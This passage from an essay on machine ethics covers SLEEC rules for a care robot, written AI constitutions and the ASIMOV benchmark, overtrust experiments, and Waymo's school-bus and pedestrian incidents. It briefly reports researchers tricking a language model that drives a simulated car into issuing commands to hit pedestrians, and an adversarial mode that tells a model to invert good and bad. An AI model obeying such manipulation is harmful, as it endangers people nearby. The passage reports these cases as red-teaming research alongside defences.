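Engineers can avoid some of these problems with narrower rules. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for writing them, usually called SLEEC after the initials of the five kinds of norm. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users agree on rules that all have the same form: when a trigger occurs, the machine must give the specified response, often within a time limit, unless an exception applies.

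Their example is a prototype robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. One of its rules covers falls, and it went through these versions:

1. When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes.
2. When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent. In that case, do not call for 4 minutes.
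3. When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person is responsive and does not assent. In that case, do not call for 1 minute.

The second version lets someone who has slipped refuse an ambulance. But an unconscious person can't assent, so the robot couldn't call for help for the person who most needed it. The third version corrects this by limiting the exception to people who respond. The robot now also has to ask whether the person is okay and detect whether they answer.

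Shortening the ban from four minutes to one resolves a conflict with another rule, which requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm sounds one minute after the fall, the smoke rule requires a call within three minutes of the fall, but the second version of the fall rule forbids one until four minutes have passed. With a one-minute ban, the robot can always meet the smoke deadline.

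But the shorter ban applies even when there is no fire. A conscious person who refuses help is now protected for only one minute, after which the rule neither requires nor forbids a call. It would be better to let the smoke alarm override the refusal without shortening the ban. Calinescu and colleagues give the smoke rule priority when they describe how the robot would run, so the shorter ban seems unnecessary.

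Software can find many such conflicts before anyone builds the robot. It can also test a model of the robot against the rules. In one example, the engineers had let the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The checking tool produced a sequence of events in which someone fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and the call went out after the four-minute limit. However, this kind of proof depends on the sensors, because the rule never triggers if the robot mistakes a person on the floor for a pile of laundry.

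### Written charters

A charter sets out in ordinary language how an AI system should behave. In 2009, roboticists dismissed the idea of building Asimov's laws into a machine because the laws are in English. One asked, "How the heck do you program that?" Language models have largely removed that obstacle, because a developer can now give a model the text itself.

Developers use charters in different ways. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its charter a constitution. Anthropic originally had a model criticise and revise its own answers against a list of principles, then used the results as training data. The version published in January 2026 keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions but otherwise relies mainly on explanations of Anthropic's reasons and on the model's good judgement. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's rules override those of a business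 using the model, and the business's rules override those of its customer. The Model Spec also has additional rules for users under 18.

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind generated constitutions for robots from data. They started with photographs of homes and offices, and had one model suggest a hazard to add, such as a small child or a chainsaw, and another edit the picture. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the scene, together with rules that would prevent the bad ones. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being." A further process improves a rule by repeatedly inventing a situation in which it gives the wrong result and amending the rule.

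They tested the constitutions on their ASIMOV benchmark, in which a model judges whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation and its answers are compared with human judgements. Some questions come from photographs, others from science fiction or injury reports by US hospitals. In an adversarial mode, the model is told to treat good as bad and bad as good but still to obey its constitution. The table shows how often Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with people.

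| Constitution | Normal mode | Adversarial mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws after ten rounds of amendment | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Sermanet and colleagues' figure of 84.3% is an average of the normal and adversarial modes. In normal mode, the model scored only about four points higher with the constitution that had the best average than with no constitution. The gain in adversarial mode is much larger, but the comparison is unfair to the model without a constitution, which was told to reverse its sense of good and bad and then had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable. With a constitution, the model only had to judge whether the instruction broke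 a written rule. The result still shows an advantage of specific rules, because "Do not leave the fenced area" means the same thing to a model with bad values as to one with good values.

The amendments greatly improved some constitutions and made others worse. The score for one set of 32 rules rose from 68.7% to 80.6% after five rounds, while the score for Asimov's laws fell by more than seven points after ten. The model is old by late-2026 standards, so these results are more useful for comparing constitutions than for judging current robots.

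Sermanet and colleagues also tested plainly harmful instructions. Earlier researchers had tricked a language model driving a simulated car into producing commands such as running into a pedestrian or ignoring a stop sign. Sermanet's team had a second model check such commands before they could reach the car. Without a constitution or special prompting, the second model was right 71.4% of the time, compared with 57.1% for guessing. It reached 100% with some generated constitutions, but also with no constitution when it was prompted to reason step by step and reminded that the situation was real. With the same prompt and a four-law version of Asimov's rules, it scored only 71.4%. The test had just seven situations, so each accounted for about 14 percentage points. It provides better evidence for using a second model as a checker than for any particular constitution.

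Robots need separate tests for discrimination because they can treat people unequally without anyone giving them a harmful instruction. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tested language models on choices a robot might make about how close to stand to someone, what facial expression to show, and whom to help in a rescue or at home. An earlier study found that a robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races. A charter whose only rule is "avoid harm" is unlikely to catch discrimination because each choice can look harmless on its own, so an auditor has to compare how the robot treats different people.

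### Kuipers's alternative

Kuipers proposes that robots should learn most of their ethics from cases. A case has four parts: a situation, the action someone took in it, the situation that resulted, and a moral value such as good or bad. He writes it as ⟨S, A, S′, v⟩. The robot would use its cases as follows:

1. It forms a detailed description of its present situation.
2. It retrieves the stored cases that began in the most similar situations.
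3. It adapts the actions that turned out well, avoids those that turned out badly, and acts.
4. When there is time, it evaluates the result and stores the episode as a new case.
5. Over a much longer period, it finds groups of similar cases and abstracts them into rules.

Suppose two people are in conflict. One of the robot's stored cases describes a fight in which one person killed the other, with the value "bad". Another describes an argument that ended in agreement, with the value "good". The robot should try to steer events towards the second case. The first case could be a detailed memory, a story such as Cain and Abel, or the rule "thou shalt not kill". A more abstract version matches more situations but is worse at distinguishing between them, such as murder and self-defence.

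The design combines three traditions in moral philosophy. Rules come from deontology, which concerns duties, and learning from examples comes from virtue ethics. The later review uses utilitarian reasoning, which judges actions by their effect on everyone's welfare. Kuipers thinks this reasoning is too slow for emergencies. After a near miss, for example, a car could identify the earlier moment when it should have slowed down. It might learn to brake when a ball rolls into the road, because a child may follow.

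This is a sketch, and Kuipers lists several unsolved problems, including whether a machine can reliably assign the moral value. Sarathy and colleagues worked through a small example of one part of it, the comparison with stored scenes. Their robot is about to bring someone a knife from behind, and it has stored three scenes: an attacker with a baseball bat surprises a victim, someone surprises a friend with flowers, and a person carrying a hot saucepan warns people before passing behind them. The bat scene matches best, with a similarity score of 0.4465, so the robot looks for a different plan. When it adds a spoken warning, the saucepan scene becomes the closest match and the robot goes ahead.

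The result is sensible, but the flowers scene scored 0.4285. If it had scored 0.02 higher, the robot would have approached with the knife unannounced and treated this as a pleasant surprise. An inspector checking whether the robot was safe would have to examine the stored scenes and the scoring method, and still might not be able to predict which scene would score highest in a new kitchen.

### Rules, judgement and a mixture of both

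Matthias Scheutz and Thomas Arnold have objected to approaches like Kuipers's on similar grounds, arguing that people must be able to trace how a robot reaches a decision, which requires explicit principles. Engineers can check a robot for violations of a written rule before it enters anyone's home, and investigators can check after an accident. People who had no part in the design can also dispute the rule. A patient's family can argue that one minute is too short a time to respect a refusal, but would find it very hard to dispute the numbers inside a trained model.

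Written rules also make decisions easier to explain. In a live demonstration, Sermanet and colleagues' checker refused to let a knife cut a person's hand and cited the rule against harming living things. The cited rule may not be the real reason for the refusal, but it gives critics a specific claim to test.

Kuipers replies that Scheutz and Arnold underestimate how complicated the world is. He compares the boundary between right and wrong actions to a fractal, a shape whose edge shows more detail however closely you look, so simple rules can approximate the boundary but never match it. Calinescu and colleagues cite Alan Turing's similar remark from 1950 that nobody can write rules for every conceivable circumstance. Sermanet and colleagues unintentionally provided an example when their checker did not let someone cut a banana because one of its rules protected fragile objects.

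Adding more rules helps only up to a point. The constitution with the best average score in the ASIMOV tests runs to almost 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel. A family or regulator could hardly check a robot's conduct against that, so much of the reason for writing the rules down would be lost. In a Robohub essay, Malle argues more hopefully that robots will have limited roles and will need only the norms of those roles. A robot in a care home doesn't have to know how to behave in a kindergarten. This argument is good for a robot that only delivers meals, but weaker for general-purpose language models, which already fill several roles.

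Both sides end up between the two extremes. Kuipers's robot eventually forms rules, and Sermanet and colleagues say that a constitution needs common sense to interpret it. A sensible mixture would set rules in advance for situations that sensors can recognise and where a mistake could do serious harm, such as a fall or a smoke alarm. Within the limits of those rules, the robot would learn things like tone of voice from examples.

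Rules that a robot works out for itself are difficult to handle. Kuipers suggests that robots may be able to copy ethical knowledge from one another. If so, one misjudged case could change the behaviour of every robot of the same model. Such a rule becomes an explicit norm only if people can read it, and someone should approve it before other robots receive it.

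## What raises the ethical stakes of a role

The ethical stakes of a role are how much harm or wrong an agent in that role can do, to whom, and how fully it can be undone. Checking every rule before a robot may use it takes time and money, and some roles justify that effort much more than others. A robot that carries clean towels around a hotel, for example, does little harm if it takes the wrong corridor.

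EU law requires officials to make comparisons like this. The AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI, which bring extra duties for the companies involved. Under Article 7, the European Commission can add a use to the list on two conditions, which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces from the July 2026 text. The use must fall within an area already on the list, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as that of the uses already there. The Commission can therefore compare a new use with those already listed without deciding how many injuries make a use high-risk.

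In making that comparison, the Commission must consider the system's purpose and how widely people use it or are likely to. Securiti's *Article 7*, a compliance company's summary, also includes whether the people at risk are in a weak position because of their age, knowledge, circumstances or lack of power, and whether anyone can reverse the outcome. Harm to health or safety never counts as easy to reverse. The Act as adopted in 2024 also lists whether a human can override the system and whether people can opt out of the result.

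### Six criteria for comparing roles

The table adapts these criteria to machines in social roles and adds two, shared failure and the visibility of harm, that have no close counterpart in Article 7. A shared failure is one fault that appears in many machines at once because they run the same software.

| Criterion | Lower stakes | Higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility | A wheelchair scrapes a door frame | A wheelchair tips its user down the stairs |
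| People exposed, and whether they agreed | One passenger chooses to ride in a robotaxi | Every cyclist on the route has to share the road with it |
| Vulnerability and dependence | A healthy adult sends away a robot that annoys her | A patient who can't stand up without the robot can't send it away |
| Time to decide, and time for a human to step in | A program posts next week's work rota on Monday | A car has to brake within a second |
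| Visibility of harm | A crash leaves wreckage and a police report | For years, a tutoring program gives a pupil work that is too easy |
| Shared failure | One robot's wheel wears out | An update makes a whole fleet misread kerbs |

Kuipers points out that moral decisions are often urgent, and gives driving as an example. A human supervisor helps only if they can notice the problem, understand it and act before the harm happens. At 108 km/h, a car travels 150 metres in the five seconds a supervisor might need to look up and take over. If nobody sees the harm, a supervisor won't correct the mistake, however much time they have.

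People can apply the same criteria and still disagree. Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione (2021), in *Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design. Learning from Autonomous Cars Ethics*, compared ethical requirements such as safety, privacy and fairness across six classes of robot, including transport, medical and social robots. Each of them ranked the requirements independently, and their rankings differed. Three people is a small sample, but they had drawn up the list together, so regulators from different professions would probably disagree more. The three also found that the requirements for self-driving cars covered nearly everything other robots need. The main exception was the psychological effect of companion robots on the people who live with them.

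### Autonomy and sensitivity

The stakes also depend on the machine that fills the role. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who wrote *Moral Machines*, compare technologies by their autonomy, meaning what they have the power to do, and their ethical sensitivity, meaning what information they can use when deciding. In Wallach's examples, reported by Yale Scientific, a hammer has neither, while a thermostat can sense the temperature and turn on a furnace.

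The danger is greatest when a machine has much more autonomy than sensitivity. A thermostat will leave the heating off on a cold night if the owner set it low to save money, because it can't detect that he is ill in bed. A robot that can lift him but can't detect when it is hurting him has a much wider gap between what it can do and what it can detect. Closing this gap is often ordinary engineering, and *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* treats sensitivity to moral implications, in limited contexts, as an extension of the work engineers already do to make machines safe.

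### Expected harm

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to SpringLex's *Article 7 Amendments to Annex III*. One way to combine them is to multiply, and including the number of exposures gives a total for a whole role:

expected harm = exposures × probability of harm per exposure × severity

Suppose an app sends a million reminders a year, one in 10,000 is wrong, and each wrong reminder does 1 unit of harm. The expected harm is 100 units a year. A robot that lifts people 10,000 times a year, drops them once in 10,000 lifts, and does 100 units of harm with each drop has the same expected harm.

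Most people would worry more about the lifting robot, and they would be right. The formula can give one ruined life the same score as a hundred minor annoyances. It also leaves out consent, so harm to a willing passenger counts the same as harm to a bystander. For a new machine, the probability is a guess, and the severity of a fall is somebody's choice. Changing that severity from 100 to 1,000 would make the robot look ten times worse than the app.

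Expected harm is still useful for comparing a machine with a person doing the same job. If human carers drop one person in 5,000, a robot that drops one in 10,000 halves the number of falls, and an objection to the robot has to outweigh that reduction.

### When identical machines fail together

Expected harm is an average, so it also leaves out whether failures happen together. If 3,000 machines each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, they average three failures a day whether they fail independently, from causes such as worn parts, or all at once from a shared software fault.

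The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day's count lies from the average, is very different in the two cases:

- independent faults: √(3,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 1.7
- fully shared faults: 3,000 × √(0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 95

If faults are independent, between one and five of the 3,000 machines fail on most days, and more than ten fail in a day only about once in nine years. If every fault is shared, all 3,000 fail together on one day in a thousand and none fail on the other days. A city that can easily recover three stranded vehicles a day could not recover 3,000.

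Shared faults are also harder to find by testing. Over a year, an inspector will see about 1,100 failures in the fleet with independent faults, but has a 69% chance of seeing none in the fleet with shared faults (0.999 to the power of 365). A year without failures is therefore weak evidence that a fleet of identical machines is safe.

Most real fleets lie between these extremes, but even a correlation of 0.01 between any two machines' failures raises the standard deviation from 1.7 to about 9.6. Machines have failed together in both robotaxi fleets and automated trading. But identical software is also easier to fix, because a single correct update can repair all 3,000 machines, whereas 3,000 human drivers would have to learn the same lesson separately.

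### People who follow a faulty robot

Human supervision reduces the stakes only if people are willing to overrule the machine. In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested this with a mock fire, described in *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led volunteers to a conference room. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building rather than the marked doorway they had come in by.

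*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* reports that all 26 participants in the main study followed the robot, although half had just watched it perform badly. The other 16 volunteers took part in smaller tests of different failures. Of all 42, 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited with it, and three left by the marked exit, Robinette told R&D World. In one of the smaller tests, the robot directed six people to a dark room with furniture blocking the entrance. Two went in and two stayed with the robot, according to The Daily Dot.

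The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that they also considered less alarming explanations. Participants may have known they were in no real danger, or followed the robot out of politeness or to complete the experiment. Most were students, who might trust technology more than other people do. These are serious doubts, since anyone who signs up for a university study can reasonably assume that the university will keep them safe.

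In the team's earlier virtual experiments, people did not follow a faulty robot. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling in danger may itself increase trust, perhaps because people want to hand over responsibility. Later simulations produced mixed results. Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, reports how many people followed a robot when it led them all the way to an exit and when it only pointed them to another robot. Some participants also saw a crowd running the other way.

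| Situation | Robot leads the way | Robot points to another robot |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd runs the other way | under 12% | 3% |

When the robot led the way, its own mistake reduced the share of people who followed it by 15 percentage points, while a crowd ignoring it reduced the share by 30. People seem to find it easier to ignore a robot when they can see others doing so. Someone alone at home with a care robot may therefore find it harder to ignore.

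Wagner nevertheless recommends that evacuation robots behave like authority figures, with police-style lights and forceful gestures, because people often ignore fire alarms. He also says that nobody should deploy such a robot until its developer has shown it will do no harm. This safeguard is essential because an authoritative manner will also persuade people to follow a robot that is wrong.

People can over-trust a robot that only gives advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 135 and 423 people. Participants saw a rapid series of images with symbols marking enemies or civilians, then had to remember which symbol went with one image and decide whether to launch a simulated missile. A robot adviser warned that it could be wrong, then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants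 reversed their identifications 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% and from 65.0% to 41.3%, respectively.

The participants were not trained soldiers. They also never learned whether they had been right, so they had little chance to discover that the adviser was useless. Real supervisors may do better, but feedback is also slow or absent in much ordinary work, including teaching and care.

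Some evidence suggests that people don't always defer to machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on military dilemmas, participants often questioned whether a machine could understand morality, and none described following it blindly. *Demographic influences on trust in artificial intelligence across cognitive domains* describes "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes prefer human judgement even when the algorithm is better on average. A possible explanation is that people doubt a machine's morals more readily than its knowledge of facts they can't check, such as where the fire is. None of these experiments tested that explanation directly, and what people write about their reasoning may not match what they would do in an emergency.

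Over-trust also makes a machine's official purpose an unreliable guide to its stakes. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act, an AI system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it is intended only for convenience or user assistance. But a family might buy a talking companion for convenience and gradually come to rely on it to notice if a grandfather falls.

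### High stakes and the need for explicit norms

A role can have high stakes and still need few new norms. An airbag must inflate within a fraction of a second, and a mistake can kill. But it makes only one decision, which engineers can specify and test in advance, and car safety regulations already cover airbags.

Machines need explicit norms more when existing rules leave them wide discretion. Suppose a home assistant logs when each member of the household comes in, and a woman asks it when her husband got home last night. It could answer, refuse or ask him first. Its choice would usually do much less harm than an airbag can, but the assistant needs a written norm more because its makers, its owners and the husband may each expect something different.

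Existing rules may also fit machines badly. If a security guard has to give his name on request, a shopper knows whom to complain about. A robot guard could recite a name and satisfy the rule without helping the shopper, so someone has to decide what it should provide instead. Securiti's summary lists existing legal protection among the Article 7 criteria, so the criteria mix how large a risk is with whether it needs new rules. A good law can make falls from a lifting robot rarer and reduce the need for more legislation, but it doesn't make any one fall less serious.

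The third consideration is whether the people affected can object or leave. Shoppers who dislike a supermarket's robot can complain or go to another shop, and the manager has a reason to care. Prisoners can't choose another prison, and staff may ignore their complaints. A written norm lets an outside inspector check a prison robot's conduct on the prisoners' behalf.

Even where the need is great, good norms may be hard to write. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, doubts that machines will achieve full moral competence, but thinks artificial moral agents may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality where moral sensitivity matters less. A robot at a clinic's front desk could probably follow a rule about who goes next, but it would have much more trouble judging whether a man who says he can wait is hiding severe pain. For decisions like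 that, the most useful norm may be that the robot must fetch a nurse.

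## Autonomous cars and the norms of the road

Drivers had detailed written rules long before any machine could drive. They also follow unwritten customs, and very occasionally they have to act when every option could hurt someone. Driverless cars have now covered enough miles to show how they handle law and custom, but what they should do in such emergencies is still mostly a matter of argument.

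Waymo runs by far the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, which brought its total to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, counted 13 metropolitan areas and cited Bloomberg's fleet estimates: more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix, 300 in Austin, 200 each in Atlanta and Miami, and fewer elsewhere. In late October, Waymo was expanding its service by nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

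California publishes the best data on trips. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. Its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger. Amazon's Zoox and Tesla run much smaller US services. Waymo's closest rival in scale is the Chinese company Baidu, which reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025.

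### Safety compared with human drivers

In the most detailed comparison, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared crashes over 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian, 82% fewer that injured a cyclist, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections. Waymo later claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). NPR adds that analyses by Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

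In 2024, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers.

Waymo has an interest in these results, but outsiders can check much of its crash data, because US companies have to report crashes of automated vehicles to the regulator. The human crash rate is less certain, because people don't report many minor crashes to the police and researchers have to estimate how many are missing. The human average also includes drunk, exhausted and speeding drivers, so a car can beat it without driving as well as a careful person.

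The comparison is weakest on deaths. About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles that people drive. By the middle of 2026, Waymo's cars had reportedly driven 170 million miles, according to Curry, in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. At the average rate, we would expect about two deaths over that distance:

170 million × 1.2 ÷ 100 million ≈ 2.0

If deaths occur independently, a fleet exactly as dangerous as average traffic, at 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, has about a 13% chance (e^−2.04) of driving 170 million miles without a death. That chance falls to 5% at about 250 million miles. The 1.2 figure is only a rough benchmark, because robotaxis mostly drive on city streets, where deaths per mile differ from those on rural highways.

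Crash statistics also leave out dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. If a car passes a school bus while children are crossing and they all get across safely, the statistics don't include the incident.

### Traffic law and the school bus

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. The rule is about as explicit as a norm can be, and buses often carry cameras that record violations.

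Waymo's cars have repeatedly broken the rule against passing stopped school buses. Atlanta's public schools reported six cases between May and November 2025. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) describes video showing that the car crossed a double yellow line in at least three of them. In Austin, the school district documented 19 violations. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when it drove past the bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025.

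In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained the fault. Its cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including public and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

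Both rules are sensible. The problem was which one took priority, as it was with the care robot's rules about falls and smoke alarms. Waymo changed the software so that it no longer put "don't block the bus" ahead of "stay stopped for the bus". An engineer could have ranked the rules this way in advance, but the old software had mostly behaved as if someone already had, and the conflict appeared only when another part of the program changed.

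The August release can't have caused every case, because Atlanta's schools had been reporting them since May. Waymo installed the fix on all 3,067 affected systems between 5 and 17 November and filed a formal recall on 10 December. A software recall doesn't necessarily take any cars off the road. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

Austin's school district said that five of its 19 violations came after Waymo had assured it on 5 November that a fix was under way, according to TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. A 20th citation followed after the update was complete. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports a further case in Austin on 25 March 2026.

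On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that NHTSA kept the total number confidential and that a query is not a finding that the fix failed.

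Both statements could be true if the cars kept passing stopped buses through the winter and then improved after a later update. But Waymo's claim is about citations, which require someone to record the violation and pursue it, and schools were closed for much of the summer. Without the number of incidents and the number of times the cars met a stopped bus, nobody outside the company can work out how often they now fail to stop.

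The fines are a weak deterrent. According to Ecoloauto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, Austin's school district sent Waymo $300 tickets, a trivial amount for its parent company, Alphabet. A regulator that can demand another recall has more influence.

### What operators should do about a known fault

Austin's school district also asked Waymo to stop running its cars when children were being picked up and dropped off. In a November 2025 email, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked whether Waymo had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A Waymo car was still on the road beside a school bus in Austin at 7:55 one morning in January 2026.

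Waymo was stricter about freeways. In the spring of 2026, its cars drove into closed construction zones at least 13 times in five weeks, first in Phoenix and then in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026). Waymo told NHTSA (2026) that its safety committee restricted freeway driving until engineers could find and address the causes. The company made this decision itself, and it affected freeway service in California. The recall covered 3,871 systems capable of driverless freeway driving. Waymo began installing the fix on 16 June and returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

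The freeway response is the better model. A useful norm would be for operators to keep cars out of any situation the cars are known to handle badly until someone has tested the fix there. For school buses, this could have meant avoiding bus routes for an hour or two on school days. The drawback is that some passengers would have waited longer for a taxi, and others would have driven themselves, perhaps less safely. But the restriction would have been temporary, and children getting off a bus can't choose which cars drive past them.

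### A remote helper's mistake

Human assistance does not always correct an autonomous car's mistakes. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, describes one of the Austin cases. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The car's software sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver passed, and the worker answered "No". The car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, and one more human driver did the same.

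Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, a reminder that the human driving robotaxis are compared with is also flawed. But the case also suggests that a person in the loop is not a sufficient safeguard, since the robotaxi had stopped correctly and then started again because of that person's answer.

Waymo could handle such questions more cautiously, because a mistaken "no" can send a car towards a child, while a mistaken "yes" makes the passengers wait. The software could keep the car stopped whenever its cameras detect flashing red lights, or require a second worker to confirm a "no". Both rules are easy to state, and an inspector could test them. The second is slower, and neither would help if the cameras and the workers were both wrong.

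The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the agency's final report to take 12 to 24 months. According to School Bus Fleet, a Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how companies use remote helpers.

### Caution near a school

Drivers also have to judge when the legal speed is too fast. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign on the other side of the road. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and ran into the road between it and a large SUV. The empty Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her, and she had minor injuries.

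The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). The agency listed the time of day, the other children nearby, a crossing guard and double-parked cars. NHTSA wrote that the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB, which had video, described a queue of vehicles. In both accounts, stopped vehicles hid part of the road when children were getting out.

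The physics shows how much speed matters. A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking:

d = vt + v² ÷ 2a

Here v is the speed, t the delay before braking and a the deceleration. The table assumes a short delay of half a second and hard braking on a dry road, at 7 m/s². The last column assumes that a child steps out 7 metres ahead.

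| Speed | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total | Speed when the car reaches the child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mph | 3.4 m | 3.2 m | 6.6 m | Stops in time |
| 17 mph | 3.8 m | 4.1 m | 7.9 m | 8 mph |
| 25 mph | 5.6 m | 8.9 m | 14.5 m | 23 mph |

At 17 mph, the car needs a little more than half the distance to stop that it would need at the speed limit. A human driver who takes one and a half seconds to react would travel over 11 metres before braking, and would hit the child at 17 mph.

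According to School Bus Fleet, Waymo said that the girl "suddenly entered the roadway" and that its car had slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. Waymo's own model predicted that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

That comparison assumes both drivers were already going 17 mph when the girl appeared. A careful driver who saw a line of cars outside a school might have been going slower. At 10 mph, the same calculation gives a stopping distance of 3.7 metres, and driving 200 metres at 10 mph instead of 17 takes about 18 seconds longer. The investigators have to decide whether a careful driver would have slowed that much, and people who drive past schools every morning will disagree about it.

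Engineers could turn some of this caution into a rule. For example, they could require a car passing stopped vehicles near a school during drop-off hours to be able to stop before the next gap it can't see into. The rule would miss some cases, such as a Saturday school concert, but it would give investigators something more definite to check than "appropriate caution".

### The San Francisco blackout

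In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across San Francisco. California law requires drivers to treat a dead traffic light as a stop sign. People then work out who goes next by making eye contact, waving or edging forward.

HeadTopics reports that Waymo's cars stalled at the dark traffic lights and blocked streets, holding up one emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Waymo suspended its service, and staff had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, and its article garbles the question sent to the remote worker in Austin, so its exact figures may be unreliable.

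Waymo said that its cars treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker, and that the blackout produced more requests than its staff could answer quickly. Requesting confirmation is a cautious choice for one car, but when hundreds of cars send requests at once, the queue grows and the waiting cars block the roads.

A human driver who couldn't decide what to do would at least try to get out of an ambulance's way. Operators could set a similar fallback rule that a car must leave the junction and park where it doesn't obstruct anyone if staff don't answer its request for help within a set time. They would also need to test how many simultaneous requests their staff can handle, since a rule that relies on staff can fail when demand is highest.

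### The choice between pedestrian and passengers

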